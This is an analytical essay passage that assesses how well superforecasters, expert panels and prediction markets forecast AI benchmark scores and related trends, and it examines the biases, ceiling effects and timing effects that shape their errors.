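One outcome with a 9% chance is not remarkable, but four unlikely outcomes all happened. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They weren't independent, but however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, the olympiad result, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the specialists. The superforecasters' forecasts were therefore too low, while the specialists' could just about have been bad luck.

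The specialists may have come closer on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters on two climate questions, where they were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

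The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. It also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, but it would also have avoided the mistake that some respondents made on Cybench by ignoring the trend.

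### Five problems out of 15

The same institute's LEAP panel made one of the clearest recent underestimates. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

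The institute said the question would resolve at 33% or more, even if later sets of problems proved harder. The forecast for 2026 was therefore already at least 19 points too low around the start of that year, and AI had reached the figure forecast for 2030 about five years early.

However, the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post, so one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points. At the time of the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was roughly three problems too low.

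The reader also argued that AI as a whole had improved less than the scores suggested, since GPT-5.2 had added only two problems to the three that earlier models had collectively solved. But the forecast was for the best single system. The collective score of 20% was also above the experts' forecast for 2026, which should have been a warning that a single model might soon exceed that forecast.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, or eight problems out of 15. Todd was on the panel and had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel average.

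Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was also more optimistic than most of the panel's. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June, so the 94% is hard to compare with earlier scores, but the forecast had already proved too low on the original problems. The self-selected respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right.

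The leaders of AI companies are the main exception in Todd's review, because they were mostly too optimistic. By his account, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, but it means that progress ran at between 0.33 and 1 times the pace they predicted. The lower figure is about half of what the AI Futures Project measured when it first graded AI 2027.

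### Why the errors don't cancel out

Averaging can hide a bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a cash-prize contest that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, Prieto worked out where the result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and a statistical test on all 69 found no evidence of an uneven spread.

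The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out only because Prieto pooled all the questions. Overestimating the number of papers did not make the crowd's benchmark forecasts more accurate.

Prieto also doubted that all of these questions measured AI progress. Some were about a list of the fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers over a few months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

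When the crowd's forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. Results fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd were well calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. The AI Digest survey's overestimate for SWE-bench Verified was milder, since most respondents' intervals contained the result.

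Correcting the AI Digest survey forecasts by their average error would not help much either. Adding 6.55 points to all four percentage forecasts would bring the mean error to zero, but the typical miss would shrink only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified would rise to 94.6%, almost 14 points too high. Respondents mainly misjudged which benchmarks would rise fastest, and adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't correct that.

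Four benchmarks are also too few to establish a bias. The errors vary so much that, even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying average error would run from about 26 points too low to 13 points too high.

The errors on different benchmarks aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.5 set the SWE-bench Verified record in November 2025 and was one of the two models behind the OSWorld record. If Anthropic had released it two months later, both scores would probably have been lower at the end of the year, and the survey would have looked more optimistic. The forecasts were linked too. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so a survey that attracted a few more optimists would probably have had higher medians on most benchmarks.

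One group's errors don't offset another's. An expert's forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro did not become more accurate because someone else forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts also covered different lengths of time: about five months for AI 2027's SWE-bench Verified forecast, about a year for the AI Digest survey, and much longer for some of the 2022 tournament's questions.

Since no score can exceed 100%, a forecast close to 100% can't be a large underestimate. The survey's forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified could have been at most 12 points too low, but it would have been 26 points too high if the score had stayed at 62%. The forecast of 62% for Cybench could have been up to 38 points too low. As scores approach 100%, the average error in points will therefore tend towards overestimates, even if forecasters are no more optimistic than before.

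Timing has the opposite effect. A record can rise but not fall, so a forecast for December can prove too low in any earlier month, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the end of December. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast proved too low a year early. Any count made partway through a year, including Todd's from October 2026, will include some of that year's underestimates but none of its overestimates.

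Selection bias affects examples of underestimates as well as overestimates. LiveCodeBench Pro, for instance, attracts attention because the panel's forecast was so low. The five AI Digest benchmarks are fairer evidence because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the results.

### The survey for 2026

In a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked forecasters, among other things, to predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of the year. The index combines 37 benchmarks, so the faults of any one test matter less than they did in 2025, and its scale doesn't stop at 100. But it gives only one result a year, which is little help in finding out whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress.

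The question is still open. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies it, with prices set by 28 traders instead of the survey's respondents. In mid-April, they gave these chances:

| Highest score in 2026 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | 10% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

These prices imply a median of about 174. The best score in January was 154, so the traders expected a rise of about 20 points over the year, compared with a recent trend of 15.5.

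Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, which already rules out the lowest range unless the scale changes. At 15.5 points a year, the record would reach about 172 by the end of December. The traders' median would then be two points too high, and Cotra's forecast of 169 would be three points too low.

The final figure may take longer to settle. Lifland can count a model that comes out in 2026 even if Epoch AI tests it in 2027. If Epoch AI changes what its scores mean, he can adjust the new scores to match the old scale or declare the question ambiguous.
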